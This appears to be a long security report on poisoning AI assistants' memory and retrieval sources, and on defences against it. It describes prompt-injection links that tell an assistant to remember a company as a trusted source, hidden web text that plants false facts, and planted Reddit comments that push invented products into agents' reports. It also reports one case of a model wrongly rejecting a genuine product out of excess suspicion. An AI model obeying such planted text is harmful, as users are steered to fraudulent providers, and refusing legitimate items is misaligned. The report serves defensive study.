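Microsoft (2026) found companies using assistants' saved memory for advertising. Their websites and emails contained links, often behind a button marked "Summarize with AI", that opened the reader's assistant with a pre-filled prompt to summarize the page and remember the company as a trusted source. If this worked, the assistant might favour that company weeks later, when the user had forgotten the link.

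Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers found 50 different prompts of this kind in links from email traffic. The prompts came from 31 real businesses in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. One of the businesses sold security products. Free software for making such links is available, which probably helped the practice spread.

These figures cover all attempts, whether or not they succeeded. Microsoft reports that their effect varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce several previously reported cases in Copilot. Copilot's protections include a filter for known injection patterns, separation of the user's instructions from outside content, and a page where users can view and delete memories. Microsoft advises users to check that page and delete entries they don't recognise. It also advises security teams to search for links to AI assistants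 that contain phrases such as "trusted source".

Pre-filled links make it harder to tell the user's words from everyone else's, because they put a marketing department's text in a logged-in user's prompt box. An application can detect that a link filled the box, so it could treat the text as outside content and ask the user before saving anything from it.

### False facts that persist

A planted memory can be a false fact rather than an instruction. *Beyond Prompt Injection*, Faizan's report for the security company Forcepoint, describes a travel assistant that reads a web page about flight disruption. Hidden text on the page names a fake company as the official provider for emergency bookings, and the assistant saves this as a useful fact. A month later, the user's flight is cancelled and the assistant recommends the fake company. TechRadar covered the work in August 2026 in *Experts find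 AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts*.

Faizan proposes storing each memory with its source, its date and whether the user has confirmed it. Software then calculates a risk score before saving it:

- The source affects the score, with a company wiki counted as low risk and an unknown web page as high risk.
- Wording meant to shape later behaviour, such as "from now on", adds 30 points.
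- A contact, supplier or web domain that is new to the organisation adds 30.
- A contradiction with an existing memory adds 40, and the software holds the new entry until the user confirms it.
- A change to a sensitive subject, such as bank details, adds 20.

The application can reject a high-scoring memory, quarantine it or ask the user about it. Faizan also recommends checking the memory again when the application retrieves it, because later information may have made it look suspicious.

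The evidence for this scheme is a short simulation, which Faizan describes as a concept. Its scoring is simpler than the list above and would raise many false alarms. The program gives 25 points to any memory the user hasn't confirmed, adds another 25 for a word such as "booking" or "contact", and treats a total of 50 as risky, so it would flag a harmless note from a web page that booking closes on Friday. The contradiction check in the full proposal is more useful because it would catch a false hotel limit if the correct one were already in memory. If the false limit arrived first, the check would miss it and might then flag the correct one.

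Experiments have planted false memories in working assistants. In *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested OpenClaw, a personal agent that keeps its memory in text files. When OpenClaw ran on GPT-5.4, a single email planted a false memory that affected later answers, without the user being told, in 87.5% of 56 cases. Piet and colleagues found that planted memories could still take effect after 100 harmless sessions, so an operator can't rely on them to fade with use.

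Users can also plant memories. TechRadar describes MINJA, an attack that does this using only ordinary questions. It planted its records more than 95% of the time and achieved the attacker's goal more than 70% of the time on three older models, though a later paper notes that the test conditions were idealised. Such an attack can harm other people only if they share a memory with the attacker. This is a good reason to give each user a separate memory, as AWS recommends for agents.

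### What restrictions cost

Refusing outside content would avoid most of these problems but make many applications useless. A recruiter's assistant has to read CVs from strangers, and an email assistant has to read email. Users may also get round a ban by pasting the text of a forbidden file into a prompt, which leaves the application with no record of who wrote it.

Piet and colleagues measured how much less useful an email assistant becomes when its memory is restricted. They built the assistant and gave it seven kinds of harmless task, some of which required it to remember earlier sessions. They also attacked it with emails that a search program had refined against each defence. The table shows their results with Gemini 3.1 Pro for two common kinds of memory, a searchable history of past conversations and a list of notes that the assistant writes for itself.

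| Rule for saving memories | History: tasks completed | History: attacks that succeeded | Notes: tasks completed | Notes: attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 99% | 85% | 74% | 85% |
| Save only what the user typed | 89% | 5% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Save nothing from a session that opened the inbox | 71% | 5% | 54% | 0% |
| Limit each memory to 80 characters | 89% | 30% | 59% | 85% |

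Each attack figure comes from about 20 test cases, so a difference of five percentage points is a single case. Without any memory, the assistant completed only 18% of the tasks.

For the searchable history, saving only the user's words looks like the best compromise on average, but it cut success on tasks that required the assistant to recall its own earlier answers from 95% to 25%. For example, a user who had worked out a study plan with the assistant might find the plan gone the next day. Under the stricter rule, which saved nothing after the assistant opened the inbox, the assistant couldn't do any task that depended on remembering something from such a session, such as a date from an invitation. How much these losses matter depends on what people use the assistant for, and Piet and colleagues know of no public data on that.

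Ma, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *ZoneClaw*, try to reduce the loss by letting the assistant remember outside claims without acting on them. They divide its memory into three zones. The first holds fixed rules written by the user, the second trusted notes, and the third outside claims, each with its source. One process reads emails and web pages and can write only to the third zone. The processes that plan and carry out tasks can't read that zone. A gatekeeper moves a claim into the trusted notes only after checking it against the rules and the existing notes, neither of which an outsider can edit directly.

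Ma and colleagues ran 480 trials with four kinds of attack and four models. Without a defence, 372 attacks succeeded. With ZoneClaw, six succeeded, and the assistant still completed the user's task in 458 trials. In the 120 trials with Claude Sonnet 4.6, 97 attacks succeeded without a defence and none succeeded with ZoneClaw. Four existing defences that the researchers had adapted for memory let through between 60 and 97. With ZoneClaw, the attackers' claims were still in the outside zone in 119 of the 120 trials, so it hadn't stopped the attacks by refusing to save them.

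In a separate test, the gatekeeper also approved all three harmless facts in each of 30 trials. When Ma and colleagues removed the cross-check, the attacker's claims reached the trusted notes in 46 of 60 trials.

Ma and colleagues also tested two attacks designed with knowledge of ZoneClaw, and neither succeeded in a combined 30 trials. Both attacks used the same email task, so the results are limited evidence about determined attackers. The prototype separates its processes through their instructions and tool permissions, but the operating system does not enforce this separation.

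## Can honest sources outvote a poisoned one?

Some poison gets past every filter, so an application can assume that a few of the passages it retrieves are false, and combine all the passages so that the false ones can't determine the answer. Ordinary RAG lacks this safeguard. The model reads all the passages together, so a planted one can discredit the others, as CorruptRAG did in Korn's test.

### Reading each passage separately

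A passage can't discredit the others if the model reads each one alone. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, built a defence called RobustRAG on this idea. It has three steps:

1. The application divides the retrieved passages into groups, by default one passage to a group.
2. The model answers the question from each group alone, or replies "I don't know" if it finds nothing relevant.
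3. A program combines the answers under a rule that limits how much any one of them can affect the result.

For a multiple-choice question, the program counts each answer as a vote and returns the most common one. Free text is harder to count, because "£150" and "up to 150 pounds a night" are the same answer in different words. The keyword method, one of two solutions in RobustRAG, counts each keyword once per answer and drops keywords that appear in too few answers. The model then answers the question again from the remaining keywords, without seeing any passages.

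The token method builds the answer one token at a time. At each step, the program runs the model on each passage separately to get a probability for every possible next token. It then adds up each token's probabilities across the passages and usually picks the token with the highest total. No passage can add more than 1 to a token's total. This method preserves more detail in long answers, but the operator needs access to the model's probabilities.

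Both methods also limit the effect of hidden instructions. An instruction can spoil the answer from its own passage, but it isn't in the prompt when the model answers from the other nine.

### When a vote is safe

For some questions, Xiang and colleagues can prove that no attacker who plants up to a stated number of passages can change the answer. Researchers call this certified robustness. For a simple vote, the condition is

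n₁ − n₂ > k′

Here n₁ is the number of honest passages that support the most popular answer, n₂ is the number that support the runner-up, and k′ is the number of planted passages. The attacker's best move is to give all k′ votes to the runner-up, but the runner-up still loses if n₁ − n₂ is larger than k′. The proof doesn't depend on what the planted passages contain, so it holds even if the attacker knows the question, the model and the defence.

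Suppose an assistant retrieves ten passages about the hotel limit in Leeds, which is £150 this year and was £120 last year. Each planted passage takes the place of an honest one, so three planted passages leave room for seven honest ones, and six leave room for four.

| Planted | Answers from the honest passages | Lead | Worst result for £150 | Certified? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Six give £150, one gives £120 | 5 | Wins 6–4 | Yes |
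| 3 | Four give £150, two give £120, one is irrelevant | 2 | Loses 4–5 | No |
| 6 | Four give £150 | 4 | Loses 4–6 | No |

An honest majority is not enough if the honest passages disagree. If three planted passages give the same answer as two outdated ones, those five outvote four correct ones. With ten passages, the vote can withstand at most four planted ones, and only if all six honest passages agree.

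The condition guarantees that the answer won't change, but not that it is correct. If most of the honest passages repeated last year's limit, £120 would win without any attacker.

For free-text answers, a program checks which keywords an attacker could add or remove. Some keywords appear in so many honest answers that they always survive, and others appear in so few that they never do. The program tries every combination of the keywords in between and checks whether the model still answers correctly. If more than about 15 keywords fall in between, the program skips this test and counts the question as unprotected.

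The keyword method is weaker when few passages are relevant. With the default settings for short answers, a keyword must appear in at least a fifth of the answers or in three answers, whichever is fewer. If all ten passages yield an answer, an attacker needs two planted passages to introduce a new keyword. If five or fewer do, one is enough.

### How many answers the proof covers

Xiang and colleagues tested RobustRAG with one planted passage among ten, using Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B. They measured certified accuracy, the share of questions for which the answer is provably correct whatever the attacker writes. It was 69–71% for multiple-choice questions from RealtimeQA (a set of news questions), 31–38% for open questions from the same set, and 26–36% for Natural Questions. With five planted passages among ten, certified accuracy was zero.

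These figures are minimums, and the defence did better against real attacks. With Mistral and the keyword method, the certified accuracy on open news questions was 38%, but the model answered 72% of them correctly under each of two published attacks. The attacks succeeded at most 15% of the time with either free-text method.

An operator can't run the proof on a live question, because it requires the correct answer and a set of passages known to be clean. Certified accuracy therefore helps an operator compare defences on a benchmark, but doesn't show whether the answer an employee has just received is safe.

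On clean data, the token method reduced Mistral's accuracy on open news questions from 69% to 62%, while the keyword method slightly increased it to 71%. Putting three passages in each group removed the token method's loss but lowered certified accuracy. Losses were larger on longer answers, and the keyword method reduced the quality score of Mistral's short biographies from 78 to 65 out of 100. Generating answers took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as with plain RAG.

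### Finding the largest group that agrees

Reducing each answer to keywords discards information that a long answer may need. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) uses the separate answers only to choose which passages to trust, then gives the model those passages in full.

The main model first answers the question from each passage alone, and the application drops any passage that leads to the answer "I don't know". A smaller model then checks every pair of answers for contradictions. A program finds the largest set of passages whose answers don't contradict each other, and the main model writes the final answer from that set. If two sets are equally large, the program chooses the one with the higher-ranked passages.

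For example, if the passages ranked first and fourth give a hotel limit of £400 and three others give £150, the program keeps those three. If only two passages answer the question and they disagree, it keeps the higher-ranked one, so it would keep the altered wiki page if that page ranked first.

With ten passages, the method needs up to 45 comparisons and 11 calls to the main model. For a list of 50 passages, the application draws 20 samples of two passages each, favouring those near the top, and compares the 20 answers.

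Shen and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4o-mini and ten passages, one of which contained a hidden instruction. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on Natural Questions and a quality score out of 100 for biographies.

| Defence | Natural Questions, clean | Natural Questions, top passage poisoned | Biographies, clean | Biographies, top passage poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.6 | 31.2 | 81.0 | 65.6 |
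| RobustRAG, keyword method | 60.4 | 57.6 | 61.2 | 60.4 |
| ReliabilityRAG | 66.0 | 59.6 | 80.1 | 77.9 |

ReliabilityRAG lost almost no performance on clean data and did much better than RobustRAG on biographies. Its proof is weaker, though, because it covers attacks on up to a fifth of the passages, and the probability of excluding every planted passage approaches certainty only as the number of passages grows. With a perfect contradiction detector, the method would exclude all planted passages if they were less than half of the total.

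The proof holds only if the detector makes few mistakes. With eight honest passages, for instance, it can wrongly report a contradiction for fewer than one in 16 pairs of honest answers. The model that Shen and colleagues used labelled about 91% of examples correctly on a standard test and 70% on a deliberately difficult one. Those tests don't measure exactly what the proof requires, but they suggest that its conditions may often fail.

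The reliability scores are also less reliable than their name implies. ReliabilityRAG takes them from the search ranking or from weights that the operator supplies. In the tests with 50 passages, Shen and colleagues gave each passage 90% of the weight of the one above it. They argue that a high rank is some evidence of quality because web search companies have spent more than two decades fighting manipulation. That argument doesn't apply to a company's knowledge base, where the ranking usually measures only how closely a passage matches the question. Attackers using PoisonedRAG and similar methods write text to rank well, so Xiang and colleagues don't treat rank as reliable information.

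Shen and colleagues also report that the sampling version still worked reasonably well with up to 40% of the passages poisoned. In that test, the poisoned passages were at the bottom of the ranking, where the method gives them the least weight.

### Estimating which sources are reliable

Reliability scores can instead come from a source's record. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, estimate these scores by comparing sources with each other, without human fact-checkers. Their system, RA-RAG, searches each source separately and gets one answer from each. The answer with the largest total weight wins:

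support for answer u = Σ vᵢ, added over every source i that gives answer u

To set the weights vᵢ, the system asks all the sources a set of test questions before anyone uses the application:

1. Every source starts with a weight of 1.
2. The system takes a weighted vote on each test question and treats the winning answer as correct.
3. It calculates each source's reliability wᵢ, the share of its answers that match the winners. "I don't know" doesn't count as an answer.
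4. It sets vᵢ = N × wᵢ − 1, where N is the number of sources, and repeats the vote until the weights settle.

With nine sources, a source that matches the winning answers 90% of the time gets a weight of 7.1, while one that matches 10% gets −0.1, so its support counts slightly against an answer.

Hwang and colleagues simulated nine sources, some of which gave true information 90% of the time and the others only 10%. A plain vote failed badly once more than four of the nine were unreliable, while RA-RAG performed much better. But it depends on the first vote, in which all sources count equally. If five of the nine agreed on the same false answers, they would win that vote and receive the highest weights.

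The team also estimated the reliability of two politicians and an account on X from 736 of their claims. GPT-4o-mini judged each claim using Google News results. It rated 17.5% of one politician's claims as true, compared with fact-checkers' 16.5%. For the other politician it was 53.9% against the fact-checkers' 60.6%, and for the X account 66.0% against 73.8%. The estimates were good for well-covered news, but Hwang and colleagues expect the method to perform poorly on specialised subjects that few other sources discuss.

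A source's average record also gives little protection against a single false statement. A company wiki might answer 200 test questions correctly and still contain the altered hotel limit, and its good record would then give the false answer more weight. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with hacked accounts. The system has to update its scores periodically, and an attacker can do damage between updates.

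When searching each source separately, the system can stop once it has answers from the four most reliable sources that have relevant information. With 1,000 sources, this reduced the average number of model calls per question from 1,000 to about nine, and the price from 9.6 cents to less than a tenth of a cent. Accuracy fell only from 78.0% to 76.8%.

### Letting the model's own knowledge break the tie

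The clustering filter that Kumar and Sahaym tested is the first of two stages in the *TrustRAG* defence. It sorts the retrieved passages into two groups by meaning and removes a group whose passages are suspiciously alike. It also compares the passages' wording, to avoid discarding honest passages grouped with a single planted one. In the second stage, the model writes out relevant information from its training, compares it with the remaining passages, and discards those that conflict or seem irrelevant. It then answers from either that information or the passages, whichever it rates as more reliable.

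With one planted passage and a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model, PoisonedRAG succeeded on 51% of Natural Questions without a defence, 40% with the first stage alone, and 11% with both stages. The model's own knowledge therefore provided most of the protection. On clean data, the model answered 69% of the questions correctly with the full defence and 70% with no passages. Success on questions the model can already answer is weak evidence that the defence would work on a company's private documents.

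*CamoDocs* (Jung, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested TrustRAG on NeoQA, a set of questions about fictional events that no model could have learned in training. With no attack under way, TrustRAG removed 91% of the retrieved passages, and accuracy fell from 29% to 6%. A company's hotel limit poses the same problem, because the model has to find it in the documents.

### Measuring how each passage affects a model

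Quan, Gao and colleagues (August 2026), in *RAGSentinel*, look for agreement in a model's internal numbers instead of in its answers. A small second model, called an encoder, reads the question alone and then the question with each passage. The difference between the two results shows how that passage changed the encoder's internal state. RAGSentinel uses these differences in four steps:

1. It keeps the numbers that respond most to the passages and limits the size of unusually large changes.
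2. It subtracts the average change, which mostly reflects the shared topic.
3. It finds the geometric median of what remains, the point with the smallest total distance to all the passages. A few extreme passages can't pull this point far from the majority.
4. It scores each passage by its distance from this point and from its nearest neighbours. The main model then answers from the closest passages, at most half of those retrieved.

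Quan and colleagues compared several defences on 100 questions from each of three datasets. The table shows their results for Natural Questions with Mistral 7B, ten passages and one PoisonedRAG passage.

| Defence | Correct, no poison | Correct, with poison | Attack succeeded | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 53% | 40% | 0.49 |
| RobustRAG | 64% | 69% | 11% | 3.15 |
| TrustRAG | 76% | 71% | 18% | 2.80 |
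| RAGSentinel | 69% | 63% | 4% | 0.99 |

RAGSentinel was the fastest of the three defences and let the fewest attacks through, but it gave fewer correct answers under attack than the other two. It sometimes replaced the attacker's answer with another wrong one or with none. The accuracy it lost on clean data varied widely between models. With Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy fell from 76% to 61% on HotpotQA and from 86% to 72% on MS-MARCO.

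RobustRAG had similar trouble with HotpotQA, where it reduced clean accuracy from 71–76% to 55–57% across three models. Many of those questions require facts from several passages, and a model that reads one passage at a time can't combine them. Xiang and colleagues suggest splitting such questions into simpler ones.

Quan and colleagues prove that RAGSentinel excludes all poisoned passages if honest passages are in the majority and the poisoned ones are far enough from them in the encoder's embedding space. They don't claim that every false statement meets the distance condition. An operator can't assume, for example, that a passage giving a limit of £400 will be far from one giving £150. RobustRAG's proof is stronger in this respect because it doesn't depend on how a model represents the poison.

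Attackers who knew how RAGSentinel worked raised their success rate on HotpotQA to only about 11%, but they couldn't run the encoder themselves. The encoder used in the main tests is publicly available, so a real attacker might guess which encoder is in use and test poisoned text against it. Quan and colleagues leave this stronger attack as an open problem.

### When honest passages are outnumbered

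RobustRAG, ReliabilityRAG and RAGSentinel all need honest passages to outnumber planted ones in the search results. A large knowledge base doesn't ensure this. PoisonedRAG's five planted passages nearly filled the top five results. Jung and colleagues planted ten passages per question. These made up less than 0.04% of the knowledge base, but RobustRAG failed because they filled at least half of the search results. RAGSentinel began to give the attacker's answer more often than the correct one when about four of the ten retrieved passages were planted.

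Retrieving more passages helps only if the extra ones answer the question. Irrelevant passages yield "I don't know", which isn't counted as a vote. Zhang, Chen and colleagues found that usually only a few passages support the correct answer. An attacker may therefore need to plant only three or four passages to outvote them.

An operator can prevent one source from voting several times by counting sources instead of passages, as RA-RAG does, so that five pages from one website count as one vote. But Hwang and colleagues allow a source to be anything from a single social media account to a whole news site, and one person can open many accounts. This is less of a problem for a company's own documents because the company knows which department controls each one. It could give finance, HR and the travel desk one vote each, however many pages they publish.

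Some questions have only one authoritative source. For example, only the finance department sets the hotel limit, so every other page that mentions it is a copy or a mistake. An operator could give the signed policy a weight of 10 and each wiki page a weight of 1. The policy would then outvote nine altered pages but lose to eleven. A simpler and safer approach would be to have the assistant answer from the signed policy whenever it covers the question, and use a vote only where no source has that authority.

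Most of these defences also protect one known question at a time. Xu and colleagues found that only two of 56 defence papers deal with attacks aimed at unknown future questions or a whole collection, compared with 31 of 64 attack papers. An operator can therefore learn little from a good certified accuracy on 100 sample questions about how a system will handle a topic on which someone has planted dozens of passages.

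### Agreement between websites

Like Carlini and colleagues, the NSA advises developers who train on crawled web pages to rely on consensus, a form of voting. For example, a developer could accept an image and its caption only if the same pair appears on many different websites. An attacker would then have to control many sites instead of one.

Voting among sites helps more when the sites are independent. Expired domains are cheap, and someone who buys ten can put the same image and caption on all of them. A program that counts domain names would treat these sites as ten sources. Honest sites also copy from each other, so one mistake in a news agency's report may appear on hundreds of sites. A developer would have to count owners and original reports, but crawled pages often don't identify either.

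Requiring consensus between sources also removes honest material. Software can easily check whether an image and caption appear elsewhere, but most original writing appears on only one site. A strict consensus rule would discard local news, specialist research and anything newly published, and keep whatever people copy most. The rule is more practical for individual facts, such as a date or a chemical formula, which independent authors can state in different words.

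The NSA also suggests adding clean training data to outnumber the poisoned examples, if there are few of them. Experiments by Souly and colleagues, published later in 2025, cast doubt on this advice because the same few poisoned documents still worked on larger models trained on far more clean text.

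## What happens when anyone can edit the source?

An attacker who can write on a page that AI systems already read doesn't need to buy any domains. Reddit, Wikipedia, YouTube and similar sites consist of user-generated content, which the public can post or edit. A company can restrict who writes to its own knowledge base, but not who posts on these sites when its application searches the web.

In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Cornell Tech researchers Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) measured how much this matters for deep-research agents. Such an agent splits a user's question into many web searches, reads the results and writes a long report with citations. The researchers found that running many searches often gives only weak protection against a single bad page, because different searches return the same pages.

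### The pages that keep coming back

The team asked three open-source agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, 176 questions on 11 topics, including cancelling a Comcast internet contract, choosing antivirus software and finding a dating app. The team chose topics where people value advice from strangers and manipulation could be profitable, so the results don't represent web searches in general.

Between 17% and 23% of the addresses that the agents retrieved belonged to eight user-generated platforms, and more than half of those were on Reddit. To an attacker, a page is most useful if it comes up again and again. Zhang and colleagues measure this as

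recurrence of a page = questions on the topic for which the agent retrieved it ÷ all questions on the topic

OmniThink retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions about comparing products. For each agent, at least ten of the 11 topics had a user-generated page that came up for two or more questions. The number of these recurring pages varied widely by topic. STORM found 48 about cancelling Comcast but only one about weight-loss supplements.

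An attacker who adds a comment to a recurring page therefore doesn't have to guess what users will ask, whereas many of the RAG experiments described earlier assumed that the attacker knew the question in advance.

### What one added sentence can do

To avoid putting false information on the live web, the team wrote software that intercepted search results on their way to the agent. If the search had returned the target page by itself, the software added a sentence of about 13 words recommending an invented product or service. Otherwise it did nothing. The chance that a report named the invention is then

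P(named) = P(page reaches the agent) × P(report names it, once the page has reached the agent)

For Co-STORM, with one altered page per topic, this is 60.6% × 50.6% = 30.7%. The table gives the results for all three agents.

| Agent | Altered page reached the agent | Invention named, once reached | Invention named, all reports | All reports, three altered pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% | 40.9% |
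| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% | 45.8% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% | 32.8% |

The paper's abstract gives 38–51% as a share of all reports, but those figures match the second column of results, which excludes reports the altered page never reached.

Some subjects were easier to poison than others. Once the page had reached the agent, an invented roadside assistance company appeared in 45% to 100% of reports, depending on the agent, while an invented cryptocurrency appeared in 0% to 30%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models screen unknown currencies more strictly than unknown roadside assistance companies.

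Two features of the experiment favour the attacker. First, the researchers picked each target page from the agents' own search records for the same questions. Anyone can run these three agents and do the same, but an attacker targeting a commercial service would have to rely on ordinary searches and would probably choose worse pages. Second, the researchers assumed in the main test that the search engine would show the planted sentence in its snippet, the extract of about 25 words under each result. The three agents normally see only this snippet because Reddit blocks simple downloads.

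A second test avoided the snippet assumption by giving the agents whole Reddit threads, with about 130 words of poison at the end. The poison made up less than 4% of the text the agents retrieved. With three altered pages per topic, 18% to 31% of all reports still named the invention. Placing the poison last made the attack harder, because some agents cut off long pages.

The team later tried 460 questions about medical supplements, based on real Reddit posts. The altered text reached Co-STORM for 99 of them, and 46 reports (10% of the 460) named a compound that doesn't exist. This rate was lower than in the main test, partly because the questions were more varied.

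This study used a more realistic test of whether a search returns poisoned content than most of the RAG experiments did. Like those experiments, it assumed that the poisoned content gets into the source. The researchers didn't test how long a planted comment would survive moderation.

### Do newer models resist?

All three agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. Three studies from 2026 tested newer models with planted recommendations, but none repeated the Cornell Tech experiment.

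The most recent study, *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (Bi, Wang and colleagues, 2026), tested ten models as search agents on a private copy of part of the web, with about 72,000 real pages and 770 planted ones promoting invented brands. The agents could search and open pages for up to ten rounds. In the simplest version of the attack, the planted pages made a claim without support, typically in a personal or community post. In the strongest, they added ratings, certificates and user feedback that seemed to confirm the claim. Some agents also received a prompt telling them to be cautious. The table covers only questions where the agent came across the invented brand, and shows how often its final answer recommended that brand.

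| Model | Bare claim | Bare claim, with warning | Apparent confirmation | Apparent confirmation, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 29.7% | 17.2% | 51.6% | 33.3% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 33.3% | 33.3% | 46.8% | 42.9% |
| Kimi-K3 | 37.5% | 10.9% | 35.9% | 18.8% |

Even a bare claim misled these models about a third of the time. The warning helped Kimi-K3 a great deal but hardly helped GPT-5.6-sol. Across the ten models, agents obtained new evidence from an independent page in about 17% of cases with the warning, up from about 2% without it. The warning also added about two searches or page visits per question and increased the text processed by roughly a quarter.

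Luo and Chen (2026), in *One Polluted Page Is Enough*, found that warning a model about unfamiliar brands can make it name a fake one more often. They took ten real search results for each of 225 products and replaced the leading brand in the top three results with an invented one. Between 13% and 74% of answers named the invented brand, depending on which of 12 models was used. A prompt to distrust unfamiliar brands raised the average by 10.5 percentage points, but the models couldn't search again to check the brand. Luo and Chen counted any answer that contained the invented name. They confirmed that nearly all such answers in the main test recommended the brand, but with the warning, some may have named it to advise against it.

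*How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models with planted pages about health, finance, law and consumer technology. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never recommended the attacker's product, while Gemini 3 Flash recommended it in 31% of cases. But in Luo and Chen's test, Gemini 3 Flash was misled least often of the 12 models, at 13%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was misled half the time.

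The two tests differ in several ways that could explain the reversal. Luo and Chen changed only a brand name in otherwise genuine pages, mostly in Chinese, and asked about topics such as restaurants and skincare. Chen and colleagues wrote whole pages in English on subjects where a model may be more careful, and let the agents search further. A developer therefore can't use a model's score on one test to judge how well it resists planted content in general. A perfect score may also reflect excessive suspicion. In a separate test of software add-ons for AI agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected OpenClaw, a genuine product, in eight of ten cases where nobody had planted anything.

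The effect of a planted page depends largely on whether it reaches the model and where it ranks. *Poisoning the Well*, a Salesforce test of search agents, found that the agents gave the attacker's answer to about 80% of questions in controlled conditions, but to only about 25% when the planted pages competed with more than 100,000 clean documents. Luo and Chen found that a single altered page misled the two weakest models 27% of the time when it ranked first. At any lower rank, it misled the six models tested only 1% to 4% of the time. User-generated pages ranked first in 52% of the study's searches, about twice their share at any lower rank.

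### Blocking user-generated sites

The most direct defence is to discard every result from a user-generated site. Zhang and colleagues tried this with Co-STORM by blocking the eight platforms. The average number of pages per question fell from 12.5 to 10.2 because the agent didn't search for replacements.

A small judge model then marked each report from 1 to 5 for coverage, novelty, relevance and depth. The average mark fell only from 4.30 to 4.26, but the researchers argue that blocking discards real community knowledge and that their scores can't measure the loss. The marks mostly reflect how well the language model writes. For example, a report on cancelling an internet contract can be well organised and relevant even if it leaves out customers' accounts of being charged after they cancelled, and a judge given only the finished report can't detect the omission.

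The objection is reasonable, but the paper doesn't measure the lost knowledge either. Its claim that blocking degrades the reports is based on a drop of 0.04 points, a slightly narrower range of sources and this objection. To settle this, someone would have to ask people who had cancelled such a contract which report helped them more.

Until then, the kind of question is a better guide than the average score to whether an application should use user-generated pages. If a question has an official answer, such as a bank's phone number or the dose of a medicine, the application loses little by ignoring Reddit. But user-generated pages may be the best evidence available when the user wants other people's experience, such as how noisy a hotel is. A developer can block these pages for the first kind of question and present them as strangers' opinions for the second.

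A fixed blocklist also misses smaller forums, including the customer forum on Comcast's own site, which the agents cited. It doesn't cover ordinary sites that an attacker has hacked, either.

Commercial services differ in how often they cite user-generated sites. For the same 176 questions, 12.1% of the citations in Google's Gemini Deep Research went to such sites, compared with 0.4% (three out of 748) in OpenAI's Deep Research. Gemini cited one YouTube video about cancelling Comcast's service in answers to 19 questions. OpenAI's figure suggests that a service can write reports while rarely citing user-generated sites. It doesn't show that the service is immune to the attack, because outsiders see only the citations, and the agent may have read Reddit pages that it didn't cite. The researchers didn't compare the quality of the two services' reports, and they couldn't test the attack on either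 service without posting false content on the live web.

A blocklist can also exclude part of a site instead of all of it. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (Zhang and Cui, 2026) reports that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, don't draw on Reddit communities marked as unsafe for work, although ordinary Google results include them. Google excludes these communities because of its content policy, not to prevent poisoning, but the same mechanism could exclude a community that marketers have overrun and keep the rest of the site.

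A milder option is to keep user-generated pages but rank them last. Luo and Chen put news and official sites first, shops second and user-generated pages third. Across six models, the share of answers that named the invented brand fell from 50% to 42%. The test probably understates the benefit against poisoned comments, because the researchers altered the top three results regardless of type. By their count, only about a third of those results were user-generated, so the new order moved many of the altered pages up.

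### Why screening the text didn't work

An application that keeps user-generated pages can try to screen their content. Perplexity filters, which look for improbable wording, did badly at this when Zhang and colleagues compared 300 clean snippets with 300 they had poisoned. They report the result as an AUROC, the ranking score explained in the section on filters. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5.

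The perplexity measure scored 0.675, but only if the detector treated predictable wording as suspicious. The poison, written by a language model, was more fluent than the average Reddit comment. An ordinary perplexity filter would have scored about 0.325 and removed real users' comments before the planted ones. Reversing the filter would not help much, because 0.675 is too low to be useful and many honest people write fluently. Two other detectors, including one designed to recognise machine-written text, scored 0.615 and 0.650.

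The team also checked whether poisoned reports looked unusual. They compared each one with a clean report on the same question, using a similarity score where 1 means identical meaning. For Co-STORM, these pairs averaged 0.86, while clean reports on different questions within a topic averaged 0.72. This comparison favors the attacker, since two reports on the same question should resemble each other more than reports on different questions. A fairer test would compare two clean reports on the same question. Poisoned reports would still be hard to spot in practice, because one extra recommendation changes very little of a long report, and an application in use has no clean version for comparison.

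A second language model could screen each snippet instead. Screening only the user-generated ones would add 7% to 11% to the number of model calls, and screening everything would add 33% to 61%. The researchers calculated these increases but didn't test how accurate the screening would be. Like the filters described earlier, it would probably be less reliable when a recommendation is plausible.

### Incidents in 2026

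Bi and colleagues describe a televised consumer investigation in China in March 2026 in which investigators invented a fitness tracker called Apollo-9 and spread fake reviews and rankings of it online. Several chatbots then listed it among their top recommendations. This was a demonstration, but it used real chatbots and the live web.

Events on r/biohackers, a Reddit community about supplements and experimental drugs, are strong evidence that companies try to influence AI answers through Reddit posts. 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* reported in June 2026 that the community's moderators had banned new posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy for this reason. A follow-up, 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*, describes an apparently ordinary user who posted screenshots from a health app and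 asked for advice about cholesterol. After other accounts had replied, the user edited the post to add a link to the app. A moderator believes that the app's makers wrote the post and used bots for some of the replies.

The community was clearly harmed, because its members can no longer start discussions on two popular subjects. Neither report shows that these posts changed a chatbot's answer. The 10% rate for supplement questions in the Cornell Tech study comes from a simulation, so it indicates only what such posts could achieve. Zhang and colleagues say the ban followed publicity about their draft paper, but 404 Media had reported the ban a week before it covered their research.

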